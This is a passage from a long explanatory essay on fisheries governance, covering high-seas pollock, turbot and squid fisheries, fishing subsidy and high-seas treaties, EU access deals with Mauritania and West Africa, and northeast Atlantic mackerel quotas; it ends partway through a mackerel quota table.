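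How much the industry's own power mattered is less clear. In New England, people who made their living from fish helped to vote the quotas out. Canada's industry could only advise the minister, who had the legal power to refuse, but the fleet's catching power grew there too. Industry votes on a council may have sped up New England's decline, but a government that wanted fishing jobs could allow too much catching power without them.

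Congress later took away some of that discretion. In 1996 it changed the definition of optimum yield so that economic and social factors could only reduce the catch below the sustainable maximum. In 2006 it required annual catch limits and barred the councils from setting them above the level their scientific advisers recommend. New England's groundfish boats have fished under firm limits again since 2010. In Canada, the fisheries minister still decides the northern cod quota.

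## Fishing just outside the line: the Bering Sea, the Grand Banks and the squid grounds off Argentina

The trawlers that left American and Canadian waters after 1977 could still fish beyond 200 miles, where no coastal state could stop them. *The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture* (1995), a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), says that distant-water fleets did not shrink, although the FAO had expected in 1980 that they would. Nearly half of the large fishing ships working in the early 1990s were built before 1974, when most countries had not yet claimed a 200-mile zone.

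Ten years after the Convention, FAO's *Marine fisheries and the law of the sea* (1993) reported large gains for a few coastal states and large losses for a few distant-water ones. Owners had still kept investing in large vessels, and fishing on the high seas had grown significantly. According to the World Bank's later summary of the review's figures, the world's sea fisheries sold about $70 billion of fish in 1989. Running the boats cost $22 billion more than that. Including the cost of capital, the shortfall was $54 billion, or about 77 cents for every dollar of fish sold.

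Gordon's theory explains why an open fishery makes no profit, but it doesn't explain losses on this scale, because owners should leave once their boats start losing money. The FAO blamed subsidies as well as open access. Governments were covering part of the loss, and an owner who had already paid for a ship might keep using it even if he wouldn't buy another.

In *Current situation, trends and prospects in world capture fisheries*, FAO officials Garcia and Newton (1995) calculated that the world fleet grew from 13.6 million to 25.3 million gross register tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume) between 1970 and 1989, while the catch rose by only 46%. After allowing for better equipment, they estimated that fishing power had more than quadrupled. The fleet would have had to shrink by a quarter to cover its running costs and by more than half to cover all its costs. These estimates are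 rough because they treat all the fish in the sea as one stock.

Much of this growth had little to do with the high seas. Coastal developing countries accounted for nearly half of it, as their share of the tonnage rose from about 13% in 1970 to 29% in 1989, and many of their boats fished in home waters. Still, the FAO called heavier fishing on the high seas the main consequence of the new zones. It listed the northeast Pacific, the northwest Atlantic and the southwest Atlantic among the areas that had suffered.

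### The Donut Hole

The American and Soviet zones in the Bering Sea surround a pocket of high seas known as the Donut Hole, which covers about 50,000 square miles (130,000 square kilometres). Pollock, a cod relative used in fish fingers and imitation crab, pass through it as they move between the two zones.

Foreign ships were catching most of the pollock off Alaska when the United States established its zone in 1977. American boats had first claim under the new law, and as more of them joined the fishery, the government cut the foreign share to nothing by the end of the 1980s. The Soviet Union also closed its waters. Dunlap attributes the foreign fleets' move into the Donut Hole to these closures and to a surplus of ships. The main fleets came from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China, and they faced no catch limit there.

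The table gives pollock catches in thousands of tonnes, from figures published by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency.

| Year | Donut Hole | American zone | Soviet (later Russian) zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181 | 1,174 | 755 |
| 1985 | 363 | 1,198 | 622 |
| 1986 | 1,040 | 1,189 | 867 |
| 1987 | 1,326 | 1,266 | 812 |
| 1988 | 1,396 | 1,347 | 1,327 |
| 1989 | 1,448 | 1,281 | 1,029 |
| 1990 | 917 | 1,686 | 814 |
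| 1991 | 293 | 1,561 | 504 |
| 1992 | 10 | 1,213 | 597 |
| 1993 | 2 | 1,254 | 677 |

For three years, ships in the Donut Hole caught more pollock than all the boats in the American part of the Bering Sea. The zones had started a new competition for fish there without ending the one inside them. Domestic boats had replaced foreign ones in the two zones, and the combined catch there rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1984 to 2.7 million in 1988. With the Donut Hole included, the catch from the whole sea almost doubled.

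The fishery collapsed as quickly as it had grown. In the first half of 1991 the fleets caught 170,150 tonnes, less than half as much as a year earlier, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The fish were gone before governments had agreed on a plan, as American officials had feared.

American boats also contributed to the collapse. The pollock of the deep central basin gather to spawn near Bogoslof Island, inside the American zone, and boats caught 265,000 tonnes there in 1991, nearly as much as all the fleets in the Donut Hole. The United States closed that ground the following year. Bad luck probably made the collapse worse, because many of the basin's pollock had hatched in one exceptional year, 1978, and too few young fish replaced them.

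In August 1992 China, Japan, South Korea, Poland, Russia and the United States agreed to stop fishing in the Donut Hole for two years. They signed a convention in June 1994, and it came into force in December 1995. It keeps the catch at zero while the basin's stock is below 1.67 million tonnes. If fishing resumes, each ship must carry an observer and a satellite transmitter, and officials from any member country may board it. Few high-seas fisheries had such strict rules at the time. But the governments gave up almost nothing by accepting them, because the catch had already fallen by more than 99%.

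The fish did not return. The members allowed limited trial fishing to look for them, and in the summer of 2006 three Korean trawlers spent about a week in the area. They caught one pollock, weighing 0.7 kilograms, according to NOAA. Nobody sent a ship in 2008, and commercial fishing has not resumed.

The pollock fishery on the American side is still one of the largest in the world. Its managers recommended a Bering Sea catch limit of 1.375 million tonnes for 2026, according to KMXT's *Federal fisheries managers hold Bering Sea pollock catch steady* (2025). Most of those fish belong to a separate stock on the shallow eastern shelf, so this is not a clean comparison of national control with open access. But one government could limit the catch on the shelf every year, while six governments had to agree before they could limit it in the Donut Hole.

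The collapse helped governments act earlier in the Arctic. David Balton, the American diplomat who negotiated the Donut Hole convention, later worked on a ban on commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, as ArcticToday's *A US diplomat who’s long worked on Arctic issues leaves* recounts. Nine countries and the European Union signed the ban in 2018, and it lasts at least 16 years. No fleet was fishing there yet, so governments had no boats or jobs to defend.

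### The seizure of the *Estai*

Canada's dispute with Spain concerned turbot, a bottom-living flatfish also called Greenland halibut. As the fisheries for northern cod and other stocks closed, Spanish and Portuguese trawlers began fishing for turbot in deep water just outside the Canadian zone. Reported catches rose from 27,000 tonnes in 1990 to 62,000 in 1994.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the RFMO for these waters, then set its first turbot limit, 27,000 tonnes for 1995. Canada and the European Union each claimed about three quarters of it. Canada cited its catches before 1992 and its special interest as the coastal state, while the EU cited its catches since then. NAFO's members voted to give Canada about 60% and the EU about 13%.

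NAFO's rules let any member opt out of a decision by objecting to it. The EU objected on 1 March 1995 and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes, or 69% of the total catch limit. If the EU and Canada had both caught the quotas they claimed, they would have exceeded the limit by almost 30%, even without any other country's catch.

Canada responded by making it an offence under Canadian law for Spanish and Portuguese boats to fish for turbot on the parts of the Grand Banks outside its zone. On 9 March, Canadian patrol ships chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* for several hours, fired a machine gun across its bow and took it to St John's, Newfoundland. The crew had cut the net loose, but the Canadians recovered it from the seabed and found a liner with a smaller mesh than NAFO allowed. Brian Tobin, the fisheries minister, had the net hung from a crane opposite UN headquarters in New York.

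The EU's fisheries commissioner called the seizure piracy, and Spain sent patrol boats to protect its trawlers. Britain, which had its own quarrels with Spanish fishermen, blocked a proposal for EU sanctions against Canada. On 26 March the Canadians cut another trawler's net.

The two sides settled in April. Canada dropped the charges against the *Estai* and withdrew the rule aimed at Spanish and Portuguese boats. It also accepted a smaller share of the turbot than NAFO had voted to give it, and the EU got a larger one. In return, every ship fishing in NAFO's high-seas area would carry an independent observer, and about a third would carry satellite trackers.

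Spain had meanwhile sued Canada at the International Court of Justice. In December 1998 the judges decided by 12 votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, because ten months before the seizure Canada had withdrawn its consent to lawsuits over conservation measures in those waters. They therefore never ruled on whether a coastal state may arrest a foreign trawler on the high seas to protect a stock.

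### The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement

The negotiators of the 1982 Convention paid little attention to fishing beyond the zones. The Convention's articles on the subject barely changed in seven years of talks, according to the United Nations' *Background paper* (1993). Some delegates suggested putting high-seas fisheries under an international authority, but the conference never adopted this. Others wanted coastal states to have specific rights over straddling stocks but did not press for a vote. The Convention leaves high-seas catch limits to "States" in general, so no particular government has to start setting them.

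Governments began negotiating a remedy, the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, in 1993 and finished in August 1995, a few months after the *Estai* settlement. The agreement covers straddling and highly migratory stocks and came into force in 2001.

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires compatible rules on both sides of the 200-mile line. Suppose scientists advise a total catch of 100,000 tonnes and the coastal state allows its boats 70,000. If the fleets outside the line set themselves a limit of 60,000, the combined limit is 30% too high, even if everyone keeps to the rules. The two sides must try to agree on compatible limits, and the high-seas rules must not undermine the coastal state's. But the coastal state cannot impose its own limit on the fleets outside, and the agreement has no formula for dividing the fish.

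The agreement also narrows the freedom to fish. Where an RFMO manages a stock, a country that has joined the agreement may fish that stock only if it belongs to the RFMO or applies its rules. This rule was meant to stop governments from staying out of an RFMO so that their boats could ignore its quotas.

Boarding rights let countries inspect ships that otherwise only their own governments could police. In waters covered by an RFMO, inspectors from one member may board a ship from any country in the agreement. If they find clear evidence of a serious violation, they notify the ship's government, which has three working days to respond. It can investigate or let the inspecting country do so. If it does neither, the inspectors may stay on board and bring the ship to port. Canada had no such procedure to use with the *Estai*.

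None of this binds a country that doesn't agree to it, and owners can move a ship from one country's register to another's. The FAO counted 1,682 fishing vessels that switched between 1991 and 1993 to open registers, which accept foreign owners. A separate FAO agreement of 1993, which also binds only the governments that join it, requires them to license each of their ships that fishes on the high seas and to make sure it follows international conservation rules.

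Members' disagreements also carry over into RFMOs. Yuan and Han (2025), in *Transformative pathways towards good governance in high seas fisheries*, report that members of the Atlantic tuna commission have sometimes set bluefin quotas above the scientists' advice to protect their own fleets. They also credit joint enforcement in the northeast Atlantic with a significant fall in illegal catches. RFMOs seem better at enforcing limits on outsiders than at getting their own members to agree on low ones.

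### Squid at Mile 201

Argentina's squid fishery has no such organisation. The Argentine shortfin squid lives for about a year and migrates in and out of the country's zone. Argentines call the high seas just beyond the zone Mile 201. Ships there hang rows of powerful lamps over the water at night to attract squid, which they catch on lines of barbed lures called jigs. The fleet stays for five or six months a year and can be large enough to see from space, according to The Guardian's *Mad fishing* (2026).

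About 400 foreign ships fished along the edge of Argentina's zone in 2010, and by the early 2020s there were about 550. Argentina had 70 to 75 squid ships inside the zone. Between 2018 and early 2021, more than 400 Chinese ships did about 69% of the fishing along the edge, and ships from South Korea, Taiwan and Spain did most of the rest. The Chinese ships increased their fishing hours by 85% between 2019 and 2024, according to an Environmental Justice Foundation investigation described in Noticias Ambientales' *Illegal fishing*. The number of ships may have stopped growing, since the news agency MercoPress (2026) put it at between 300 and 500 in July 2026.

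Some owners register their ships under flags of convenience, in countries that supervise them loosely. Milko Schvartzman, an Argentine researcher who campaigns against illegal fishing, counted at least 13 such ships in the 2024–25 season and named Cameroon and Vanuatu as new flags in the area, according to Diálogo Américas' *Argentina Steps Up Surveillance Against Chinese Illegal Fishing*. Diálogo Américas is a US military magazine, and much of the reporting on this fleet comes from governments and campaigners who want it to leave.

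Much of that reporting also wrongly calls the whole fishery illegal. Some ships do cross into Argentina's zone or hide their identity, but there is no limit on how much squid a ship can catch outside the zone.

The catch is equally uncertain. MercoPress puts the foreign fleets' catch at 1.5 to 3 million tonnes a year, which is almost certainly far too high. The fishery supplied 12.2% of the world's squid in 2023, according to the Environmental Justice Foundation. World squid catches are roughly 3 million tonnes a year, so that share would be about 350,000 tonnes.

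A regional fisheries management organisation would need to decide which countries border the squid's range, but Argentina and Britain both claim the Falkland Islands and the waters around them. The Atlantic tuna commission covers the area but does not manage squid. Nuestromar Foundation's *The dark business of Chinese fishing in Argentine waters* reports a proposal for a joint initiative by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. The three could coordinate their patrols, but they could not limit the catch at Mile 201 without the cooperation of the countries whose ships fish there. Since 2020 China has closed part of the area to its own squid ships from July to September, when most of the season is over.

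### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Argentina's fleet has had two good years despite the ships fishing outside the line. In 2025 the country exported 193,385 tonnes of squid worth $550 million. By early in the 2026 season, its jigging ships had landed 96,132 tonnes, about twice as much as a year before, according to Tridge's *The quantity of Argentinean squid landings*.

Squid catches differed greatly from place to place. In early 2026, squid were plentiful between 44 and 46 degrees south, but 53 ships that went farther south found very few and turned back, an Argentine government scientist told MercoPress. At the start of the 2025 season, 18 ships had caught 700 tonnes of high-quality squid in the south. The Falkland Islands' 2026 season ended with catches well below the ten-year average, though the islands' fisheries department saw no immediate cause for concern.

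It is hard to judge overfishing from either good or bad catches. Nearly all the squid die after spawning, so each year's catch depends on the young spawned the year before and on the temperature and currents they encounter. Such a stock can double in one season and collapse in the next. Bad years are dangerous because nobody can order the foreign fleet to stop early and leave enough squid to spawn.

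Foreign companies also fish inside Argentina's zone. Companies of Chinese origin own 63.1% of the squid jiggers that fish there under Argentina's flag, according to a 2026 report by Schvartzman that MercoPress covered. SeafoodSource's *Chinese companies control nearly two-thirds of Argentina's own squid fleet* explains the report's estimate that Chinese tax rules give these companies a 21% price advantage on sales to China, worth about $45 million a year. They can use the money to buy more Argentine ships and firms. Unlike the ships at Mile 201, theirs must follow Argentine seasons and licences. But the Argentine government is also expanding the fleet and is expected to license 18 new vessels.

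### How much of the race moved outside

The Donut Hole shows that fleets shut out of a zone can wreck a stock just beyond it. But the idea that the race moved to the high seas is a much weaker description of the world's fisheries as a whole, because by Barrett's figure 97% of the catch is taken inside the zones.

In 1995, the FAO estimated that the high seas' share of the marine catch had risen from about 5% in the 1970s to more than 10% in the 1980s. The second figure may be too high. Distant-water fleets took 10.5% of the catch in 1989, but this included fish they caught under licence in other countries' zones.

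Those fleets also shrank soon afterwards, and some of their ships were scrapped. Their catch fell from 9.1 million tonnes in 1989 to 4.7 million in 1993, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up and its successor states could no longer afford to subsidise distant fishing. The new zones had not reduced the distant-water catch by that much in more than a decade.

Catches of species that live mainly in the open ocean kept rising, from 3 million tonnes in 1976 to 8.5 million in 2000, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Trends in high seas fisheries*. But many of these fish are tuna, which boats also catch inside the zones, and demand for tuna would have grown even if the law had not changed.

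Argentina's zone determines where Chinese squid ships fish, but the history of the fleets is another reason to doubt that it explains much of why there are so many. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their distant-water fleets in the 1960s, before the zones, while China's emerged only in the mid-1980s, according to NOAA. Most Chinese squid ships off Argentina were therefore never expelled from anywhere. Without the zone, they would probably have come anyway and fished closer to shore.

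At its peak, the Donut Hole supplied less than 2% of the world's marine catch, but fishing there helped to destroy the basin's pollock, because a small share of the world catch can still be most of one stock.

### Subsidies and the new treaties

Subsidies matter especially at the edge of a zone, where boats can reach only part of a stock. In the earlier worked example, a sole owner ran 200 boats and kept the stock at 600,000 tonnes. Suppose a quarter of those fish are outside the zone at any time, and the coastal state's boats can follow them across the line but foreign boats must stay outside. A foreign boat would catch 150 tonnes a year, worth $150,000, but would cost $200,000 to run, so nobody would send one without a subsidy.

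If a foreign government pays half that cost, each owner clears $50,000 and more boats come. They stop coming when the stock is down to 400,000 tonnes and each boat catches just enough to break even. By then there are 400 foreign boats, and the coastal fleet's catch has dropped from 120,000 tonnes to 80,000.

The coastal state cannot rebuild this stock by fishing less. If it cuts its own fleet to 100 boats, the fish begin to recover, which makes the trip profitable again for foreign boats. Their number rises to 800, and the stock settles back at 400,000 tonnes. Ending the subsidy would let the stock recover, because the foreign boats would then lose money even at the larger stock.

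The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, bans subsidies for fishing outside both national zones and the areas of RFMOs. It also prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing and restricts them for fishing on overfished stocks. By mid-2026, 120 WTO members had accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Life below water*. China is one of them, and because no RFMO manages squid at Mile 201, the ban should cover subsidies for its squid ships there.

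Violations will be difficult to prove because a ship that buys subsidized fuel may spend part of the year off Argentina, where the ban applies, and part in the Pacific, where an RFMO manages squid and the ban does not apply. The World Bank estimated that governments spent roughly $10 billion a year around 2000 on subsidies that enlarged fishing capacity, almost two thirds of it on fuel. WTO members would also have to bring cases against one another, and a government that loses can stall by appealing, since the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. The ban also does not cover the tax advantage for Chinese-owned ships inside Argentina's zone.

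Most subsidies that simply help owners build or run too many boats remain legal for now. Governments are negotiating over these subsidies. If they have not finished by September 2029, the existing agreement will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

The high-seas biodiversity treaty came into force on 17 January 2026 and had 89 parties by 1 June. Its members can create protected areas on the high seas, only 1.66% of which had any protection that spring. They must also assess the environmental effects of new activities there and will share the benefits from genetic material found in marine life. If they cannot agree on a protected area, a three-quarters majority can create one, though a member that objects on certain grounds can opt out.

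The treaty does not set catch quotas, and its members must not undermine existing RFMOs. Where an RFMO already regulates fishing, members can only recommend measures to it. Off Argentina, where no RFMO regulates squid, members could in principle create a protected area that restricts the fishery, but the restrictions would not bind countries outside the treaty. Closing the high seas to fishing altogether, as some researchers propose, would need a separate agreement. The treaty's members meet for the first time in January 2027.

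## West Africa: coastal states sell access to foreign fleets

Many foreign fleets kept fishing inside the new zones by paying for access. Off northwest Africa, cold water rising from the deep feeds huge schools of small pelagic (near-surface) fish such as sardines, sardinella and horse mackerel. European and Soviet ships had fished there before the zones existed. Mauritania's new zone gave it control of rich grounds, but it had few industrial boats to fish them and few ships to patrol them. Article 62 obliged it to offer other states the surplus it could not catch, though it could charge for the fish. Critics argue that poor states in this position sold their new property back to the fleets they had just excluded.

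### How an access agreement works

A coastal state can sell licences to individual foreign shipowners, make a deal with their government, or let a foreign company fish through a local partner. The European Union negotiates such deals for all its members. A standing agreement contains the general rules, and a protocol lasting a few years sets the price, the tonnage and the number of boats. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019), the EU pays Mauritania a yearly sum from public funds, partly for access and partly to support the country's own fisheries, and shipowners pay fees on top.

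While a coastal state has a fishing agreement with the EU, EU boats cannot buy private licences there, so they have to leave if the protocol lapses. The coastal state promises not to give other foreign fleets better terms.

The crews supply much of the catch data. Under the 2015 protocol with Mauritania, each side had to tell the other when the fleet reached a catch limit, and the EU then had to make its members stop fishing, according to the European Commission (2015). But the Commission's 2019 evaluation found that boats fishing for black hake had gone well over their limit in some years. Mauritanian observers regularly sailed on tuna ships but rarely on the others. The Mercatus Center's *Advancing the International Law of the Sea* points out that regulators elsewhere have the same problem, since the fishing industry is their main source of data.

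### What the EU bought from Mauritania

The EU's agreement with Mauritania dates from 1987 and is its largest with any outside country. Under the protocol that ran from November 2021 to November 2026, the EU paid €60.8 million a year, of which about €3.3 million supported Mauritania's fisheries policy, according to the European Commission's *Mauritania* page. In return, EU boats could take up to 280,050 tonnes of fish a year. Within that limit, up to 19 large freezer trawlers could catch 225,000 tonnes of small pelagic fish. The rest was mostly tuna, hake and shrimp. Boat owners paid €75 a tonne for sardines and sardinella, €140 for mackerel and horse mackerel, and €450 for shrimp.

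Most of the boats were much smaller than the pelagic trawlers. Spain's 33 licensed vessels caught a total of about 15,700 tonnes in 2024, according to Baird Maritime's *Spain and Mauritania discuss fisheries cooperation ahead of agreement renewal talks*.

The value of the fish is harder to establish than the price of access. The EU's own evaluation of an earlier agreement with Morocco found that European boats landed about 44,000 tonnes a year and sold it for about €30 million, or nearly €700 a tonne. That was some €6 million less than the €36.1 million the EU was paying, according to *Here is the evaluation report of the Morocco fish deal* by Western Sahara Resource Watch, which campaigns against such deals.

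Suppose a trawler off Mauritania catches 10,000 tonnes of sardinella and sells it for €700 a tonne, or €7 million. The owner pays a fee of €750,000, about 11% of the sales. The EU's access payment came to €205 for each tonne its boats were allowed to catch. If they caught only half of what they were allowed, the EU paid €410 for each tonne they landed, or €4.1 million for this trawler's fish. Together, the fee and the access payment would give Mauritania almost 70% of the value of the catch, mostly from European taxpayers. The true share for sardinella is probably lower, because shrimp and tuna are worth more per tonne and should account for more of the payment.

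Mauritania was therefore being paid for its fish. But an owner deciding whether to send a ship considers only the €750,000, so the public payment works like the subsidies that kept foreign boats at the edge of the zone in the earlier worked example.

### Chinese, Russian and reflagged boats

Much less is known about China's arrangements, many of which are contracts between companies and governments. In 2015, the fisheries scientist Dyhia Belhabib and her colleagues estimated that the EU paid about 8% of the value of the fish its boats took off West Africa between 2000 and 2010, and China about 4%. They also estimated that the EU reported 29% of its catch there and China 8%. The payments look small beside those in the Mauritanian example because the estimates cover the whole region and include large estimated unreported catches. They also count Chinese building projects as payment, although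 China may have had other reasons to fund them.

The best-known Chinese contract is a 25-year agreement that Mauritania signed in 2010 with the Poly Hondone group, which promised to invest about $100 million in a processing complex. The agreement included access to octopus, the country's most valuable catch for small boats. Chinese vessels gradually replaced European ones in that fishery, according to the Coalition for Fair Fisheries Arrangements (CFFA), a Brussels group that campaigns for African small-scale fishers. The EU has had no octopus quota since 2012.

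Russia, like the EU, has negotiated access with coastal governments. Under a 2016 agreement with Morocco, it paid a fixed yearly sum plus 17.5% of the value of the catch. Unlike a fixed fee per tonne, this gave Morocco a share of any rise in fish prices.

Foreign owners can also register ships locally, so a ban on foreign-flagged boats would miss many of them. CFFA (2022) reported a claim by Mauritanian fishers' groups that six Spanish vessels and one Portuguese vessel had taken the country's flag to fish for octopus. The claim was hard to check because the official licence list left out the ships' names. In Senegal, the Environmental Justice Foundation traced about 44% of the licensed industrial boats to foreign interests in 2025, mainly Spanish and Chinese. Ghana bars foreigners from owning trawlers under its flag, but the foundation estimated that Chinese companies controlled about 90%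 of these trawlers through local front companies.

### Overfished stocks and small boats

More than half the fish stocks between Morocco and the Gulf of Guinea are overfished, with little sign of recovery, according to the journalist Sharon Atieno's summary of the FAO's 2025 review. Worldwide, 35% of stocks are overfished. Along the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, fleets fish more than 85% of stocks sustainably. These percentages are shares of stocks, not tonnes, so they do not measure how much fish West Africa has lost.

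Small boats provide most of the jobs in fishing. In Mauritania, according to CFFA, they account for about 47,000 direct jobs and, counting indirect jobs, more than 65% of all jobs in sea fishing. They land over a third of the catch there. In Senegal, where fish is the main animal protein for many people, fish consumption fell from about 29 kg per person in 2009 to 18 kg in 2018.

Foreign trawlers are only part of the reason. Senegal's canoes land around 80% of the national catch, and the government has helped their owners buy outboard motors and fuel. In Mauritania, small-scale fishing provided about 30,000 jobs in the mid-2000s, according to CFFA (2006). By the group's figures, the workforce has since grown by more than half, though the two counts may define a job differently.

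Mauritania's octopus fishery shows how hard it is to separate the fleets. Small boats caught 9,000 tonnes of octopus there in 1992, then faced growing competition from European trawlers and Chinese-built national ones. Scientists have considered the stock overexploited since 1998. Mauritania now divides a total catch limit among small boats, coastal vessels and industrial ships. The small boats share one quota, which they regularly exceed. Their representatives say the quota is too small and blame foreign industrial boats for a substantial share of the young octopus caught. They also oppose individual transferable quotas, which they expect companies to buy up. But a shared quota gives each crew a reason to hurry, and fishing is intense as soon as each closed season ends.

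In Mauritania, a local industry took over much of the sardinella fishing from foreign ships. From about 2010, investors built dozens of plants there that grind fish into meal, mostly for export as feed for farmed fish and animals. Each tonne of meal takes four or five tonnes of fresh fish. In 2012 the government moved foreign pelagic trawlers farther offshore, where they found less sardinella. The biologist Ad Corten and two Mauritanian colleagues found in 2017 that boats supplying the fishmeal plants had taken much of the fish the trawlers left behind. This local fleet included Turkish ships chartered by Mauritanian companies. The government has since reduced the number of boats that supply the plants.

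Like Iceland and Newfoundland, where domestic boats replaced foreign ones, Mauritania developed a local industry, but it never fully removed the foreign fleets.

### Why owners sold too much

A sole owner would limit sales of fishing access to protect future income, but a government may not expect to be in office when the fish recover. Army officers overthrew Mauritania's government in 2005 and again in 2008. If halving foreign access cost the treasury €20 million a year and the stock needed five years to recover, a government that lasted three years would lose €60 million, and later governments would get the benefit.

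Access fees also reach the treasury directly, while most of the income from small boats goes to crews, traders and factories. From 2006 the EU paid Mauritania €86 million a year. The total turnover of small-scale fishing in 2004 was €70–80 million, according to CFFA, and the government could collect only a fraction of that in tax. A finance minister short of cash had good reason to prefer the foreign fleet, even though small boats provided most of the jobs.

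The payments usually rise with the amount of fishing. Under the 2015 protocol, the EU owed more for each tonne of tuna its boats caught above a reference amount. Towers's *EU-Mauritania Fisheries Negotiations Suspended* reported that the two sides suspended an earlier round of talks after failing to agree on money, among other points. The EU had tried to lower both the quota for small pelagic fish and the payment, so Mauritania stood to lose income by agreeing.

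Governments can more easily sell access on bad terms when they do it in secret. Before Senegal's 2012 election, its fisheries ministry licensed dozens of foreign trawlers, many of them Russian, to fish for small pelagic species without a public agreement. Canoe fishermen protested, and the new president, Macky Sall, cancelled 29 of the licences soon after he took office. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry in Mauritania examined Poly Hondone's activities, ten years into the company's 25-year contract.

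Even a careful government has trouble policing the waters where it sells fishing access. Alkaly Doumbouya and colleagues estimated in 2017 that illegal fishing cost six West African countries, including Mauritania and Senegal, about $2.3 billion a year. The countries' patrols and inspections recovered only about $13 million. The $2.3 billion figure depends on uncertain estimates of unreported catches, but losses would far exceed the amount recovered even if the figure were much too high.

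Sardinella also migrate between the waters of Morocco, Mauritania, Senegal and Gambia. If Mauritania sells less access, its neighbours can sell access to some of the fish it leaves. In the earlier worked example, four states sharing a stock would lose over a third of the possible profit even if each limited its own fleet sensibly. No RFMO sets a catch limit for these stocks, and the countries negotiate separately with foreign buyers. The Pacific island states got a far better price for tuna by setting terms together.

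### The case for the agreements

Defenders of the EU's agreements say they give poor countries steady revenue for fish their own boats would not catch. They add that the terms are published and that the agreements include money for patrols and research. The terms are far easier to check than those of most private contracts. Anyone can look up the fee for a tonne of sardinella, and the Commission publishes evaluations containing criticism of its own deals.

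The promise to fish only the surplus has had mixed results. When scientists found no surplus of octopus off Mauritania, the EU got no octopus quota. But the protocols of 2015 and 2021 both allowed 225,000 tonnes of small pelagic fish, and the 2019 evaluation found most of the targeted stocks overexploited across the region. EU trawlers caught an average of 51% of that amount between 2015 and 2019, which limited the damage. The European Commission (2021) said the next protocol would gradually bring the quota into line with actual catches, but that protocol's overall limit was 280,050 tonnes when it expired.

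A surplus is also impossible to calculate without knowing how much other fleets catch. According to the 2019 evaluation, Mauritania's information on its total fishing effort was too incomplete for this. The EU can limit its own boats, but the size of the stock also depends on what other fleets catch.

The support for patrols and research came to only €16.5 million over five years, about 5% of the EU's total payment, and Mauritania had to divide it among several purposes. Much of the earlier support went into infrastructure, including a new port at Tanit, while work on surveillance and science ran late. Fishers also told CFFA that when Mauritania extended closed seasons beyond the protocol's terms, some European boats kept fishing while local boats had to stop.

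European governments argue that worse fleets would replace theirs. Latvia warned in June 2026 that Russian, Chinese or Turkish companies would take over the fishing if the EU left, perhaps through reflagged ships or joint ventures, according to the Council of the European Union's *European fisheries in Western Africa* (2026). Latvia has an interest in the EU staying, since about half its catch comes from Mauritanian waters. But Chinese boats did replace European ones in the octopus fishery, which supports the warning. Mauritania therefore has reason to cap the total catch of all fleets, since the presence of EU boats does not by itself keep the others out.

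### Renewals and suspensions up to 2026

The EU's agreements in the region have recently broken down. Its protocol with Morocco expired in 2023, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled the deal invalid because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to it. EU governments approved new talks in January 2026, but none had taken place by June.

In May 2024 the European Commission formally warned Senegal that it was doing too little against illegal fishing. Senegal's fishing protocol with the EU expired that November, and the Commission does not intend to propose talks on a new one, according to its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the 2019-2024 Protocol* (2026). The protocol covered mainly tuna, plus some hake, so ending it did little to relieve pressure on the sardinella that Senegal's canoe fishers depend on.

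The EU's fishing protocol with Mauritania expired on 14 November 2026, and about 30 Spanish vessels had to leave, according to Cridem's *L'UE et la Mauritanie concluent un accord sur un nouveau protocole*. Negotiators agreed on a new one eight days later. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes €217m fishing deal with Mauritania amid stock reassessment* (2026) gives the main terms, which should take effect in early 2027 if both sides approve them.

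| | 2021–2026 | 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch allowed (tonnes a year) | 280,050 | 126,700 |
| EU payment for access (€ million a year) | 57.5 | 40.2 |
| Access payment per tonne allowed (€) | 205 | 317 |
| Support for Mauritania's fisheries (€ million a year) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

According to Cridem's *Mauritanie-Ue*, owners must also give Mauritania's public fish distributor 3% of their catch, up from 2%, and at least 60% of the crew on shrimp, bottom-fishing and pelagic boats must be Mauritanian. The EU is providing a separate €41 million grant for ports, fish processing and other maritime projects.

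The price rose partly because the old quota was inflated. Assuming EU boats use the whole new quota, Mauritania will get more public money per tonne landed than before only if those boats had been landing more than about 181,000 tonnes a year.

The cut in fishing is also smaller than it looks. The EU's ambassador said in an interview carried by Cridem's *Accord de pêche Mauritanie–UE* that nearly 90% of the cut falls on small pelagic fish, partly to reduce competition with traditional fishers. That implies a new limit of around 90,000 tonnes for these species, about 60% below the old one but only 20–25% below what EU trawlers caught between 2015 and 2019. The cut from more recent catches may be deeper, because Latvia says its ships alone had been taking roughly 90,000 tonnes.

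Mauritania has agreed to sell less fish and accept €17.3 million a year less, which governments in its position have rarely done. Sardinella will benefit only if fishmeal boats, other foreign fleets and neighbouring countries do not catch what European trawlers leave.

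## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: one stock, several national owners

Rich countries with good scientists and well-equipped coastguards have also overfished a stock they share. Northeast Atlantic mackerel spawn mainly west of the British Isles and in the Bay of Biscay, then swim north in summer to feed. They pass through the zones of the European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. The last two belong to the Danish kingdom but not to the EU, and they run their own fisheries. Russian boats fish for mackerel on the high seas, but boats took 86% of the 2024 catch inside the zones. That figure comes from *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises these governments on catch limits.

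### Quotas that add up to more than the advice

Each autumn ICES advises a maximum catch for the following year, and the governments negotiate over the total and how to divide it. If they can't agree on the division, each sets its own quota. The quotas can then add up to more than the advised catch, as Canada and the EU together claimed more turbot than NAFO's limit allowed. Each government can still say it took only a fair share of the advised catch.

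The table gives the results in thousands of tonnes, mostly from ICES. The 2026 quota total is the sum of Russia's quota and the European Commission's (2026) estimate for the coastal states. The expected catch for 2026 comes from NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

| Year | Advised catch | Sum of quotas | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 373–487 | 444 | 489 |
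| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 |
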